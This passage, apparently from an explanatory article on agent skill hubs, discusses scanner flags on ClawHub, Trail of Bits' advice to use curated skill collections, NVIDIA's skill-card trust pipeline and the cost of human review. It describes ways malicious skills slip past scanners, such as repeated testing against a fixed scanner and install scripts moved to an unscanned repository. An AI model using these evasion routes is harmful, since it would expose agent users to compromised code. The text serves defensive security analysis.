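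Flags can also encourage authors to make their skills harder to review. In *False positive*, the publisher iret77 objected that ClawHub still flagged the skill clawsy although the new version contained only documentation. The publisher had moved the install scripts to GitHub and now instructed users to download them from the repository's main branch. The move may be innocent, but the scripts were no longer in the package that ClawHub scans, and iret77 could change them at any time without releasing a new version.

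### Curated collections and their costs

Trail of Bits advises against using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar hubs for agents that work in sensitive settings. It recommends that organisations choose skills for their staff, drawing on trustworthy open-source collections such as its own. Its main argument is that attackers can keep testing malicious skills against a fixed scanner until one passes. An organisation that controls where skills come from and who can approve or update them doesn't depend on the scanner's result.

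A curator inside a company can also find out who runs the package registry and whether the company's sandbox blocks AF_UNIX sockets, and this advantage may matter even more for honest workarounds.

Trail of Bits has an interest in recommending a collection it maintains. Its tests show that scanners fail, but it doesn't report how often curated collections admit malicious skills. A curator who only reads descriptions, or who lists a repository without pinning a commit, could easily miss a malicious skill.

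Thorough curation takes a lot of work. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes a skill as "a set of statements about what it does and how safe it is". NVIDIA's process replaces those statements with evidence that a reviewer can check. The skill's author supplies test tasks and a skill card, a document with details including the owner, intended use and risks. NVIDIA scans the skill, looks for duplicates, and has agents attempt the tasks with and without it. Someone must fix each high-risk finding or record why they accept it before NVIDIA signs the folder. A recorded exception would suit the LibreOffice helper, because a later reviewer could rely on a check by someone other than the skill's author.

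ClawHub also publishes skill cards, but generates them itself. OpenClaw says the hub verifies their contents and doesn't take them from the publisher's description. That makes the cards more independent than ones written by a skill's author, but their description of what a skill can do is only as reliable as the automated review it is based on.

Human review on this scale would be very expensive. OpenClaw reports thousands of publishing events on ClawHub every day. If there were 2,000 and each took half an hour to review, the hub would need 125 reviewers working eight hours a day. At the same rate, reviewing each of the 67,453 skills in its public dataset once would take about 34,000 hours, or roughly 20 years for one full-time reviewer. The half hour is a guess. Many updates would take less, but reading an unfamiliar script and testing it in two sandboxes could easily take longer.

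A collection that people can review will therefore be much smaller than a public hub. Curators will tend to choose authors they already know, so a newcomer's useful skill may wait a long time for review, especially if it contains a strange workaround. Updates will also arrive later, which gives others time to discover a malicious release but delays security fixes. If Anthropic fixed the helper's library loading, users of a pinned copy would keep the vulnerable version until a curator approved the new one.
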